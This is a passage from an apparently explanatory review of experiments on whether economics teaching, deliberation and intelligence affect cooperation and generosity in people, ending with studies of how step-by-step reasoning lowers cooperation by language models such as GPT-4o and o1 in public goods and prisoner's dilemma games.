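A computer gave each student one of three texts at random. The self-interest text explained that economists assume everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their own payments. It showed how to find the best choice by working backwards from what an opponent might do, then applied this method to the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. The control text used the same two games to explain how economists describe a game's players, actions and payments, without discussing how to play. The third text described how people play in real experiments, and reported that proposers in one ultimatum game offered about 45 percent of the money on average.

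The table compares the self-interest text with the control text. The effects are difference-in-differences estimates.

| | Self-interest text, before and after | Control text, before and after | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game offer | $8.76, $4.70 | $8.37, $7.76 | −$3.45 | $0.58 |
| Dictator game gift | $4.89, $3.10 | $5.07, $4.72 | −$1.43 | $0.50 |
| Defection in prisoner's dilemma | 59%, 82% | 63%, 74% | +12 points | 6 points |
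| Public goods contribution | $6.99, $5.99 | $6.83, $6.45 | −$0.62 | $0.58 |

The evidence is weakest for the two social dilemmas. The 95 percent interval for the effect on defection runs from about 0 to 24 points. For public goods contributions, it runs from a fall of $1.76 to a rise of $0.52, so the text may have had no effect or cut contributions by a quarter. Ifcher and Zarghamee suggest that either their sample was too small to detect the effect or students did not know how to apply the lesson to a game with four players.

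Neither a better grasp of strategy nor lower expectations of others can explain why students gave less in the dictator game after reading the text, because none of the texts discussed that game and the person dividing the money has no opponent to predict. The students may have cared less about the other player, felt freer to keep the money, or done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Experimenters call this last possibility a *demand effect*. It is a serious concern here because the self-interest text, headed "How to play games such as those you just played", presented its analysis as a guide to how people should decide. Courses more often use the self-interest model to predict what people will do than to advise them. To reduce demand effects, Ifcher and Zarghamee presented the texts on screen, without a lecturer, and arranged the payments so that nobody could match students to their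 earnings. They also argue that lecturers influence students in a similar way, so this influence is part of the effect of teaching. That is a fair point about the classroom, but a student who wants to please a lecturer has no reason to behave the same way with friends or colleagues.

Reading the self-interest text did not raise proposers' average earnings, which were $9.46, compared with $9.73 in the control group. Their partners accepted 66 percent of offers instead of 85 percent, and earned half as much on average ($3.64 instead of $7.27). The text had explained that accepting any offer was the responder's dominant strategy, and readers seem to have overestimated how many responders would follow it.

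The text about real behaviour did not make students more selfish in any of the games, so learning about the games was not enough to produce that effect. This text even seems to have made responders slightly more demanding in the ultimatum game. The increase in selfishness came from a text that combined the self-interest assumption with advice on how to play.

### The same decision as a table or a formula

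Economics students also spend a lot of time solving maximisation problems, which might affect their choices even if nobody tells them to be selfish. Rubinstein, in *A Sceptic's Comment on the Study of Economics* (2006), tested this with a question about layoffs. Students imagined that they were vice president of a pest-control company during a recession and recommended how many of 196 workers to keep. The company would make a profit of 0.4 million shekels a year if it kept all 196, and its highest possible profit, 2 million, if it kept only 100.

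Some students saw a table listing the profit for seven different numbers of workers. Others saw only a formula, in which *x* is the number of workers kept:

profit in millions = 2√*x* − 0.1*x* − 8

With *x* workers, adding one more raises profit by about 1/√*x* − 0.1. This reaches zero when *x* is 100, so profit is highest at 100 workers in both the formula and the table. Students of economics, business and mathematics were randomly given either the formula or the table, while all the law and philosophy students received the table. The percentages below are the shares of students who chose to keep exactly 100 workers.

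| Subject | Table | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, Hebrew University | 49 | 74 |
| Economics, Tel Aviv University | 45 | 77 |
| Business (MBA) | 33 | 73 |
| Law | 27 | – |
| Mathematics | 16 | 75 |
| Philosophy | 13 | – |

Rubinstein acknowledges that the differences between students of different subjects could come from selection or training. Neither can explain the difference between the two versions, because students within each subject were randomly assigned to one or the other. Across the four groups that received both versions, the share who maximised profit rose from 37 to 75 percent. The rise was largest among mathematics students, whose degree doesn't teach the self-interest model.

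Rubinstein excluded answers below 100, which he treated as mistakes. They made up 10 percent of answers with the formula and 5 percent with the table. The result would hold even if everyone he excluded from the formula group had meant to keep more than 100 workers, because 67 percent of that group would still have maximised profit.

Rubinstein argues that a mathematical presentation hides the conflict between profits and workers. The other answers suggest a more specific explanation. In the same four groups, the share who kept every worker was about 11 percent with the table and 14 percent with the formula. What nearly disappeared was compromise. About half of those who saw the table chose something between 100 and 196, but only 11 percent of those who saw the formula did. The table shows at a glance that keeping 144 workers costs only 0.4 million in profit, whereas the formula requires a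 separate calculation for each compromise. Students may have cared just as much about the workers but not done the extra arithmetic. (Researchers who test language models on games face a similar choice about how to present the payoffs.)

Rubinstein also asked what a real vice president would do. Between 45 and 58 percent of each group that saw the table predicted profit maximisation, with no significant differences between disciplines. A more cynical view of managers therefore does not explain why economics students chose more layoffs. Most philosophy students expected a real vice president to dismiss more workers than they would themselves.

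Maximising the company's profit isn't free-riding, though, because the profit goes to the families who own the company, and a student might think that a vice president has a duty to them. The question was also hypothetical. Later evidence suggests that much of the gap between students of different subjects comes from selection. *Large Effects of Small Cues* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2009 replication by Cipriani and colleagues, economics students in their first week dismissed as many workers as more advanced ones.

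### Law students and their instructors

Yale Law School came much closer to assigning a whole course at random. It required new students to take contracts and torts, assigned the students to instructors at random, and let each instructor design the course. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, classified these instructors as economists, humanists or neutral, mainly by their graduate training. They tested 66 students in April 2007, when first-year students had finished the courses several months earlier and third-year students more than two years earlier.

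Each student made 50 choices in a dictator game in which the cost of giving varied. This let Fisman and colleagues separate selfishness from a concern for efficiency, meaning a preference for a larger total. Suppose you can keep 50 tokens, give another person 100, or choose a proportional mixture. A selfish person would keep everything, someone who wants the largest total would give everything, and someone who wants equal payoffs would use a third of the budget for the other person, leaving each with about 33 tokens. If you could instead keep 100 tokens or give 50, the selfish person and the person who wants the largest total would both keep everything, while equal payoffs would take two thirds of the budget.

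Students taught by economists but no humanists spent an average of 14 percent of their budget on the other person. Those taught by humanists but no economists spent 27 percent, and the rest spent 17 percent. In a regression that accounts for the many choices to give nothing, the gap between the economists' and humanists' students was 21 points, with a standard error of about 10. The economists' students also responded more to the cost of giving. They kept nearly everything in 54 percent of choices when giving was cheap and 75 percent when it was expensive, compared with 35 and 42 percent for the humanists' students.

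In a social dilemma, selfishness discourages cooperation, while a concern for efficiency encourages it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperation always raises the players' combined payoff by $1, from $2 to $3 or from $3 to $4, so a player who wants the largest total will cooperate. If economics makes students both more selfish and more concerned with efficiency, they could give less in an ordinary dictator game without cooperating less.

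The results also don't clearly show that the economists made anyone less generous. Their students gave only 3 points less than the neutral group, so the humanists may instead have made their own students more generous. In the regression, among students who weren't purely selfish, the economists' students were about 18 points below the humanists' students, and the neutral group was about 17 points below them.

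There were also few instructors. One economist accounted for more than half of the sample's exposure to economists, and one humanist for more than half of its exposure to humanists. Random assignment makes the students comparable but not the professors, so the results might reflect these two people rather than their disciplines. The humanist was Markovits, one of the researchers. If his former students knew the experiment was his, they may have tried to give answers they thought he would like.

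### Ten minutes on the paradox of voting

Elections resemble a social dilemma with millions of players. Everyone benefits from a working democracy, but one vote almost never decides the result, and voting takes time. In the simplest rational choice model, a citizen votes only if

probability of deciding the election × benefit of winning > cost of voting

If a victory is worth $10,000 to you and your vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, the expected benefit of voting is one cent. Yet many people vote, which political scientists call the paradox of voting.

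*To vote or to abstain?* (Blais, Pilet and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that Blais and Young ran during the 1993 Canadian federal election. They gave a talk of about ten minutes on this paradox to five university classes, and compared those students with students in five other classes. The talk lowered turnout by 7 percentage points. This result is unusually relevant because the students were making a real decision outside the classroom, where the researchers could not watch them.

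Blais and Young found that the talk reduced turnout mainly by weakening students' sense that they had a duty to vote, although it had not mentioned duty. But the talk taught a narrower model than rational choice theory requires, in which only the outcome of the election matters. Blais and colleagues say it is unclear whether rational considerations caused the fall in turnout.

The experiment compared only ten classes. Students in the same class share a lecturer and often friends, so one politically active class can affect the result much more than one politically active student. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain.

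There is also some evidence that such lessons can have an effect for weeks, at least on attitudes. Brunk (1980), in *The impact of rational participation models on voting attitudes*, found that people were more negative about elections a month after discussing a rational model of voting. A feeling of duty remained a major reason to vote in that study too.

### Economic words and names for games

Some experiments use *priming* instead of teaching. Researchers expose people to words or images connected with an idea and test whether this affects a later decision. Molinsky, Grant and Margolis (2012), in *The bedside manner of homo economicus*, asked 50 managers to put jumbled sentences in order. For 24 of the managers, half of the sentences contained economic language, such as "analyze costs and benefits". All the managers then responded to two employees who needed to hear bad news.

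Managers who had seen the economic language expressed less compassion. Molinsky and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker empathy and partly to a belief that showing emotion would be unprofessional. Across their three experiments, economic words reduced compassion only when the bad news had economic consequences. This fits better with the idea that people follow different rules in business situations than with the idea that they became less caring in general, which should have reduced their compassion about other bad news too.

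Snir and colleagues primed students in Israel and the United States with a word-search puzzle before asking them Rubinstein's layoff question. Students who had looked for words such as "inflation" and "monopoly" dismissed more workers than those who had looked for neutral words. In a separate experiment, words such as "solidarity" had the opposite effect, including on economics students. The effects were at least as large as the usual gap between economics students and others. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and Snir and colleagues note that priming effects fade quickly.

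The name of a game can also affect how people play it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play a multi-round prisoner's dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others, with the same payoffs. Players cooperated more in the "Community Game", starting in the first round. People who knew the players had greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and their judgements of who was cooperative did not predict who cooperated.

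Priming experiments have often failed when other researchers repeated them. Molinsky and colleagues borrowed their method from an earlier study in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words related to old age. When Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated that study with automatic timing, they found no effect unless the experimenters expected one. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological findings at 36 sites, and an experiment on reminders of money was one of the clearest failures. The first experiment by Molinsky and colleagues had only 50 managers, so its result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

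The effects of a game's name have replicated better. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time, but the difference disappeared when the second player could see the first player's choice. This suggests that the name mainly changes what players expect from each other. If it had changed how much they cared about each other, it should still have mattered when the second player could see the first player's choice.

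### From a short lesson to a degree

These experiments best support two of the routes from training to behaviour described earlier, changes in what people think is permitted and changes in what they expect of others. Students who heard about the paradox of voting felt less duty to vote. Molinsky and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues (2011), in which a brief statement about the social benefits of self-interest made greed seem more morally acceptable. On expectations, PsyPost's *The concept of homo economicus inhibits people's sense of trust* describes three experiments by Xin and Liu in which belief in *homo economicus* reduced trust in other people, though they measured trust only with a survey.

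The evidence for a loss of concern for others is weaker. It consists mainly of the smaller gifts in the dictator game at Santa Clara, which could be a demand effect, and the Yale results, which could be due to a few instructors.

Even if these effects are real, they can't simply be added up to predict the effect of a degree. Suppose that every lesson raises defection by 12 percentage points, as the text at Santa Clara may have done, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next lesson. Straight after the *n*th lesson, the total effect is

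12 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

If *r*, the share of the effect that lasts until the next lesson, is zero, defection rises by 12 percentage points after each lesson and returns to normal before the next. If *r* is one half, the total increase never exceeds 24 points, however many lessons students take. If *r* is close to one, ten lessons would raise defection by more than 100 points, which is impossible, so later lessons would have to add less. An experiment that measures behaviour only right after a single lesson is consistent with all three cases.

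Ifcher and Zarghamee's data offer some evidence on whether the effects of economics training accumulate, but it is hard to interpret. Before reading the self-interest text, about 70 percent of students who had already studied economics or game theory defected, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Defection then rose by 23 percentage points in both groups, bringing the untrained students to the level where the trained students had started. The earlier courses might have had a similar effect that lasted, or less cooperative students might have chosen those courses. Earlier training did not make students less responsive to the text, as it might have if they had already absorbed its message.

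Ash, Chen and Naidu found lasting changes in the decisions of American federal judges after they attended a brief programme in law and economics. The judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences. But they were not assigned to the programme at random, and their rulings reflect views about law and policy more than willingness to cooperate.

The semester-long study at Amherst by Girardi and colleagues is the best check on whether brief effects on cooperation and generosity build up. The self-interest text at Santa Clara lowered dictator game gifts by a little under a third of a standard deviation. If each lecture in a microeconomics course had even a fraction of that effect, and the effects lasted, Girardi and colleagues should have been able to detect the total by the end of the semester, but they found no discernible change in generosity. Either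 most of the immediate effect fades, or ordinary lectures have much less influence than a text that tells students how to play.

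## Deliberation and intelligence in people without the training

Economics courses teach students to stop and work out which choice has the highest payoff. If careful thought lowers cooperation on its own, this habit, rather than the self-interest model, might explain any training effect. Researchers can test this idea on people without the training by varying how long they think or by comparing people of different reasoning ability.

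### Cooperation as a habit

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued that people often cooperate out of habit. In daily life, people mostly deal with others they will meet again and who can retaliate, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes automatic. Someone who brings this habit to a one-shot game with strangers will cooperate unless she stops to think. According to this theory, the *social heuristics hypothesis*, deliberation in such a game always favours self-interest and should therefore lower average cooperation. In a Harvard Crimson article by Fatima Mirza, Rand warned that executive education, which trains people to decide rationally, might make them more selfish.

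Rand and colleagues first found that people who decided faster contributed more in a public goods game. This could just mean that generous people find the choice easier, so the researchers ran two experiments, one online and one with college students in a laboratory. They randomly assigned some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds.

For the laboratory experiment, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, calculate that students under time pressure contributed 49.4 percent of their money, compared with 40.8 percent for those who had to wait. The gap is 8.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of −1.8 to 19.0, so chance could explain it. About half of the participants failed to answer in time. Rand and colleagues excluded everyone who broke the time rule, which widened the gap to 15.3 points.

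### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated the laboratory experiment in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants and with Rand's advice on the procedure. Each player in a group of four received $4, or a similar amount in local money, and the experimenters doubled whatever the players contributed. The instructions stated outright that a player personally loses money by contributing. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay, in percentage points.

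| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who obeyed the time rule | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The interval for everyone in the replication runs from −2.6 to 1.9 points, and results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. But among people who obeyed the rule, the gap was large and fairly close to the original one, so someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the replication had succeeded.

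The bottom row is misleading because dropping the slow people undoes the random assignment. Suppose that a third of people decide quickly and give 72 percent of their money, that the rest decide slowly and give 57 percent, and that the instructions don't change what anyone gives. Average giving is 62 percent in both groups. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the limit, only the quick deciders remain under time pressure, and that group's average rises to 72 percent. Anyone can wait ten seconds, so the other group keeps all its members and its average stays at 62 percent. The resulting 10-point gap comes entirely from selection.

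In the replication, only 34 percent of people under time pressure answered within ten seconds, while 92.5 percent of those told to wait did so. In the Danish laboratory, the 42 people who met the time limit gave 73 percent of their money on average, and the 65 who missed it gave about 41 percent. People who waited as told gave 60 percent. Time pressure therefore seems to raise giving by 13 percentage points when only people who followed the instructions are counted, but to lower it by more than 7 points when everyone is included.

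Including everyone also has a drawback, because some people told to hurry still took longer than ten seconds. Others would have answered within ten seconds even without the time limit, as 7.5 percent of those told to wait did. The share answering within ten seconds was therefore only about 27 percentage points higher among those told to hurry. If the instruction affected giving only by changing this share, dividing the overall result by 0.27 gives the effect of deciding within ten seconds, which is about −1.4 points, with an interval from roughly −10 to +7. That interval includes an effect of +5 points but excludes +10 or +15.

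That interval probably favors the hypothesis too much. In all but one of the laboratories, people under time pressure took between 12 and 15 seconds on average, and people told to wait took between 22 and 34. So most of those who missed the limit had still hurried. If hurrying made people more generous, some of the effect should have appeared among them.

Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain the result either. More than a third of participants failed at least one question about which contribution would earn the most for themselves or for the group. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded them, people told to hurry and people told to think still gave about the same amount (a difference of −0.6 points).

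### Where the dispute stands

In the replication register kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* lists three failed attempts to repeat the 2012 findings. Rand's own 2016 review of 51 studies had been more favourable, putting the average effect at about 4 points with everyone included. It covered time pressure and other ways of encouraging intuition, such as giving people a second mental task.

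A later meta-analysis added 36 experiments, and the average effect fell to 2.2 points. Most of that effect came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion or reason when choosing. Those told to use emotion contributed about 15 points more than those told to use reason. In the other 76 experiments, the average effect was 1 point and not statistically significant.

Telling people to follow their heart may create a demand effect. They could interpret it as a request to be kind, and interpret "use your brain" as a request to calculate their own gain. The self-interest text at Santa Clara had the same weakness.

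Rand (2019) replied that better experiments, in which more people obey the instructions and understand the game, should find larger effects. In the later meta-analysis, experiments with higher compliance did not have clearly larger effects. Improved tests have also produced conflicting results. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, reported that their improved tests supported the social heuristics hypothesis. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, a stricter limit of five seconds had the opposite effect. People decided in about 5 seconds instead of 28 and contributed 62 percent of their money instead of 65, an only just significant difference. Capraro and Cococcioni, in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, argue that people can still reason under mild time pressure, and they found more selfish choices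 under extreme time pressure.

The results for simple generosity are similar. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 subjects and found that encouraging intuition had an average effect very close to zero.

An average near zero could result from effects in opposite directions that cancel out, but it makes deliberation a poor explanation for a gap as large as the one between economics majors and others in the 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment. A researcher would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 1 point.

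However, these experiments test only a weak version of what a course might do. Waiting ten seconds gives people time to think, but a student who has learned to look for a dominant strategy may use that time differently.

### Intelligence in repeated games

How well people reason also seems to matter a great deal in repeated games. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had students at the University of Warwick take an intelligence test and return two days later to play repeated games for money. They put higher-scoring and lower-scoring students in separate sessions without telling them why. Nearly all the participants came from outside economics and had never taken a game theory class.

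In the main game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 units a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. When a game ended, players started another with a new partner, and this continued for 45 minutes.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five repeated games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring one. Proto and colleagues also tried other games to find out when intelligence makes a difference.

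| Game | Gain this round from breaking the agreement | Chance of another round | Higher-scoring group compared with lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 units | 75% | Much more cooperation by the end |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 units | 50% | Similar and low, apart from one session |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 4 units | 75% | More compromise |
| Stag Hunt | None | 75% | No difference |
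| Battle of the Sexes | None | 75% | No significant difference |

In the Stag Hunt, two players do best if both choose "stag", but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing, while choosing "hare" guarantees a smaller amount. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different outcomes and both get nothing if they fail to settle on one, so the natural solution is to take turns. In both games, a player who breaks an agreement loses money immediately. The version of the Battle of the Sexes with a compromise adds an outcome that is good for both players, but either can earn slightly more for one round by abandoning it.

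The groups therefore differed where players had to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, and they usually gained 2 units by doing so but lost more in later rounds. Psychologists have found a similar failure, called *goal neglect*, in simple tasks where people can state a rule but forget to apply it. Higher-scoring players responded to defection at least as harshly as the others, so they were not simply more forgiving.

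They don't seem to have been kinder either. When Proto and colleagues asked participants why they cooperated, the two groups were equally likely to agree that it felt right or made them feel nice. Agreeable people cooperated more at the start, but that difference faded with experience.

Players also benefited from having more intelligent partners. In sessions that mixed higher- and lower-scoring students, cooperation rose over time in both groups. When lower-scoring students played only with each other, cooperation was about 14 percent lower than in the mixed sessions, and they earned about 3.5 units less per round. By punishing defection and reliably returning to cooperation, the higher-scoring players may have taught the others that cooperation paid.

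The result for the shorter prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret, because selfish players could have sustained cooperation there too. By the threshold given earlier, these payoffs require at least an 8 percent chance of another round, and the chance was 50 percent. Proto and colleagues take the result as evidence that intelligent people don't cooperate unconditionally, but their claim that the groups behaved alike requires setting aside one of the four higher-scoring sessions, in which cooperation rose. Intelligence may therefore have had some effect in the shorter game too, and the experiment doesn't show that intelligent players cooperate exactly when it benefits them.

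### One-shot games and games with a future

The two sets of experiments suggest that calculation might lower giving in one-shot games, where keeping the money pays more, and raise cooperation in games where a partner can respond. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* reports an experiment in Rand's line of research that supports part of this. Time pressure made no difference when contributing was also the best choice for the individual, so thinking longer didn't make people less cooperative in general. In a true dilemma, time pressure increased contributions, but only among people who were both trusting and new to such games.

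The claim about one-shot games is still weak. In the 21-laboratory replication, excluding people with experience of similar studies did not produce the predicted effect, and the effect of time pressure did not depend on how much people trusted others. Bouwmeester and colleagues did not report a separate result for people who were both trusting and inexperienced, so the predicted effect could still exist in that group.

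Studies of ability in two-player games played only once also have mixed results. Proto and colleagues cite Burks and colleagues (2009), who found that people with higher intelligence scores sent more money to a partner in a trust game, although a purely selfish pair would send nothing. When they moved second, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) studied the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the prize grow. People with more skill or training in backward induction came closer to the theoretical prediction of ending the game at once. That skill is much closer than general intelligence to what a game theory course teaches.

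The evidence on repeated games is stronger, because the difference was more than 40 points and the other games help explain it. The result also fits Dal Bó and Fréchette's finding that experience raises cooperation when another round is likely. However, nobody can assign intelligence at random, and high scorers may differ from low scorers in ways the researchers did not measure. All the participants came from one university. The experiment shows what groups of able reasoners do in a repeated game, but a course that teaches reasoning might not have the same effect.

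Reasoning well can also make people less cooperative if it leads them to expect less cooperation from others. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence, and this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew their partners had scored lower. Students who have just learned game theory might likewise cooperate less with people who haven't, if they doubt an untrained partner will see why cooperating benefits them both.

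## Language models made to reason before choosing

Researchers can repeat the time-pressure experiment on a language model without its main weakness. In the 21-laboratory replication, about two thirds of the people told to hurry missed the time limit. With a model, a researcher can require an immediate answer or a set number of written steps, and ask again if the reply doesn't comply. Each run also starts with no memory of the others, so the same model can play under both instructions and the two sets of runs differ only in the instruction. No other design for models comes closer to a randomised experiment on people.

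An instruction to reason may change more than the amount of reasoning, for instance by suggesting that the obvious answer is wrong. Also, a hundred separate runs of one model all test the same subject, so they can measure an effect on that model precisely but provide little evidence about other models or other wordings.

### Written steps and second thoughts

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play their one-shot, all-or-nothing public goods game 100 times in each condition, with 100 points per player. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of runs when it answered directly, in fewer than 40 percent when it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, and in 33 percent when it had to write 15. The drop from 96 to 33 percent is 63 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 53 to 73.

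In a second test, Li and Shirado let the model answer and then told it, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut cooperation by 57.7 percent, so about 41 percent of the second answers were to contribute. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was a mistake. Nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so almost any changed answer would count as defection. One could test this explanation by giving the same prompt to a model that had defected and seeing whether it switched to contributing.

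The experiment with numbered steps avoids this problem because the model answers only once. It required replies in a structured data format, which might affect choices, but contributions fell similarly in the reflection test, which used plain text. Together, the two tests are good evidence that GPT-4o contributes much less in this game when it works through the decision first.

Li and Shirado compare this with the human pattern of "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". But people in the large replication gave about the same amount whether they hurried or waited, so the comparison is doubtful and the model's 63-point fall needs a separate explanation.

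### The goal behind the reasoning

One of the five-step reasoning chains that Li and Shirado describe suggests an explanation. GPT-4o first clarified the objective, then analysed the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compared them. Its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado's prompt did not mention self-interest or give any other goal, and it described preferable strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain. Choosing between two payoffs requires an objective, so the model had to supply one, and in this run it assumed self-interest. If it had aimed for the largest group total, the same arithmetic would have favoured contributing, because each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the total. Li and Shirado don't report how often the model's reasoning included this assumption. An experiment that stated the goal, selfish in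 some runs and collective in others, could show whether reasoning itself lowers cooperation or only makes a model better at pursuing a goal.

Other experimenters do supply the goal. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), only the last line of the prompt changes between the reasoning conditions, which makes the comparison clean. However, every prompt describes the model as "a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs", and the description of the prisoner's dilemma reveals the Nash equilibrium, a confound that the paper acknowledges. A model that reasons its way to defection after reading such a prompt may only be following instructions.

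Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested how much the information in a prompt matters when every agent reasons step by step. In their games, four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between a green action and a harmful or passive one. Some agents were told their role's motives, and some saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. The rest had only a role label or a story about the situation.

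In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the equilibrium was for all four agents to avoid the green action. Agents given descriptions of their motives almost never reached it, even when they could see the payoffs. When agents had no such descriptions but could see the payoffs, Alibaba's smaller Qwen model reached it in 65 percent of runs and the larger one in 90 percent. Llama and Mistral models never reached it in any condition. Step-by-step reasoning was therefore not enough to produce the selfish outcome. But the agents without descriptions were also told to act strategically, which may explain part of the result.

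The Qwen models' choices are harder to explain as good calculation in the other 41 scenarios, where the green outcome was an equilibrium and so no agent could gain by abandoning it alone. Among agents without a described identity, the larger Qwen model reached equilibrium in 96 percent of runs when it had only the story, but in 17 percent when it saw the payoffs. These figures exaggerate the change in individual choices, because a single wrong choice among the four agents prevents the outcome. If the agents chose independently and were equally likely to choose correctly, each agent's chance of doing so fell from 99 to 64 percent. That is still a large fall in cooperation where cooperating was in each agent's interest. The model may have misread a table of 64 numbers, or treated "strategic" as meaning "uncooperative".

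### Pairs of models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado also compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. Their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs in the first section's table, multiplied by 100. The gifts below are averages out of 100 points, and the other figures show how often the model cooperated, as a percentage of 100 runs.

| | Dictator game gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
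|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version was less cooperative in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Special reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection, since in the prisoner's dilemma DeepSeek V3 nearly always defected without it and Claude nearly always cooperated even when using it.

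The pairs may also differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, and Li and Shirado assume from the close dates that the two share their foundations. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, which compares an older generation of models with a newer one that can reason, lists training data, scale, safety tuning and training on human feedback among the other changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the best comparison, because users can switch extended thinking on or off in the same model. Its cooperation also changed the least among the models that cooperated to begin with, by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. But writing out steps was enough to lower GPT-4o's cooperation to 33 percent in the public goods game, so reasoning could account for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

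The dictator game helps narrow down what changed. o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of runs, and its gifts in the remaining runs averaged half the money. A purely self-interested player would always give nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who gives away half feels enough guilt to cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate. On that reading, o1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma because it doubted its partner or applied a rule about this kind of game, rather than because it cared only about its own points. Gifts from Gemini and DeepSeek fell further, which is easier to explain as less concern for the other player, since a dictator doesn't have to predict a partner's choice.

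Results on punishment were less consistent. In one game, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had stolen from another player. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of runs and o1 in 59 percent. In the abstract of their published article, Li and Shirado write that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement". The claim about norm enforcement is too strong for the results in their preprint, where the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less in one of the three punishment games but more in the other two.

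### Mixed groups

To see how reasoning affects other players, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mixture, for ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. If these totals exclude the points that players were given each round, the maximum is 4,000, and the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98 percent of the time and the o1 groups about 19 percent.

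In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. The rules guarantee that a player who keeps the points finishes each round 100 ahead of one who contributes, so the higher earnings are not a sign of skill. If one o1 player keeps its points and three GPT-4o players contribute, the o1 player ends with 250 and each GPT-4o player with 150. With two of each, every player gets 100 from the pot, so each o1 player ends with 200 and each GPT-4o player with 100. Every player would also end with 200 if all four contributed, so two defectors gain nothing compared with full cooperation.

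In groups with two players of each model, GPT-4o started at 95 percent cooperation and declined, while o1 started at 20 percent and rose. The group as a whole ended below 50 percent. GPT-4o behaved like a conditional cooperator, whose contributions depend on what others contribute. o1's reasoning therefore also lowered cooperation by GPT-4o, which did not reason before choosing.

Different information about future rounds may explain why Proto and colleagues' higher-scoring students learned to cooperate in repeated games while cooperation in groups of o1 stayed at about 20 percent. The students knew there was a 75 percent chance of another round. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models that the game would continue, because the models' training data might have included the idea that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. o1 therefore had little basis for predicting that contributing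 now would bring returns later.

### When models know the game will continue

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, did tell models about the future. Seven open models played against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, knowing that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another. In one condition they reasoned in writing before choosing, and in the other they gave only their choice. The researchers also varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. These are the cooperation rates, in percent, for the prisoner's dilemma with no past rounds visible:

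| | Choice only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.0 | 47.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.8 | 42.3 |
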